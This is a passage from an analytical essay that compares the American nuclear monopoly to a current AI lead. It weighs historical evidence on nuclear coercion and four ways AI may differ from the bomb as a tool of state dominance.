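The data also contain little evidence about the monopoly years. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of failed threats by nuclear powers includes no American threat before 1964, evidently because the United States made few such threats while it had the monopoly.

Downes and Glaser count Japan in 1945 among the successes, and argue that a nuclear advantage helps most when it surprises the target, as it did then. A government that knows about a rival's weapon can avoid crises in which the weapon would matter, or prepare for them. Stalin knew about the American bomb, but a state that suddenly revealed a powerful AI capability might find its rivals as unprepared as Japan was.

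### Where AI may differ from the bomb

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) compares the present American lead in AI to the nuclear monopoly. He calls American self-restraint in the late 1940s striking, but warns that China's leaders may not want to rely on it and might act first, for example by taking control of Taiwan's chip industry. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, and AI may differ from the bomb in four ways that matter here.

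AI can be copied almost at once. The United States took about three years to accumulate 50 bombs, whereas a finished AI model can run the same day on every suitable computer its owner has. This weakens the argument that a government with a monopoly would have too few weapons to dominate others. But nobody has yet shown that fast copying can give anyone military dominance, since factories still have to build the drones and interceptors.

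AI might also work without visible violence, which would remove much of what repelled Truman and the officials who wrote NSC-68. An attack on a rival's computers could meet Sechser and Fuhrmann's condition that the attacker lose little by attacking. States already attack each other's computers, but none has shown that it could disarm a nuclear power this way. Secret weapons are also hard to use as threats, because a government that revealed how it could get into a rival's systems would be telling the rival what to repair.

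Dominating other countries with AI may require few people. Atomic bombing needed few aircrew, but occupying the Soviet Union would have taken millions of soldiers. American forces shrank from 12 million in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947, and in January 1946 thousands of American soldiers in Manila demonstrated to be sent home. An army of machines would not demand to go home, so both the practical and the moral limits on conquest would be weaker. No such army exists yet, though AI has already let some Chinese police departments hire fewer officers.

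Finally, AI may help its holder stay ahead. The bomb did not help American physicists do research or hinder Soviet ones, but AI might speed up the leader's research and help it sabotage everyone else's. A government that expected to keep its lead would feel less of the pressure that moved Russell in 1948, to act before rivals caught up. But restraint would also have to last much longer. Truman had to hold back for only four years before the Soviet test. If each leader had a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that ten in a row would do so would be only about 60%.

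Of the four differences, AI's ability to entrench a lead like this is the least proven, but it would weaken the reassurance the most if it proved real. So far, the American lead has not stopped China from working on its next models.
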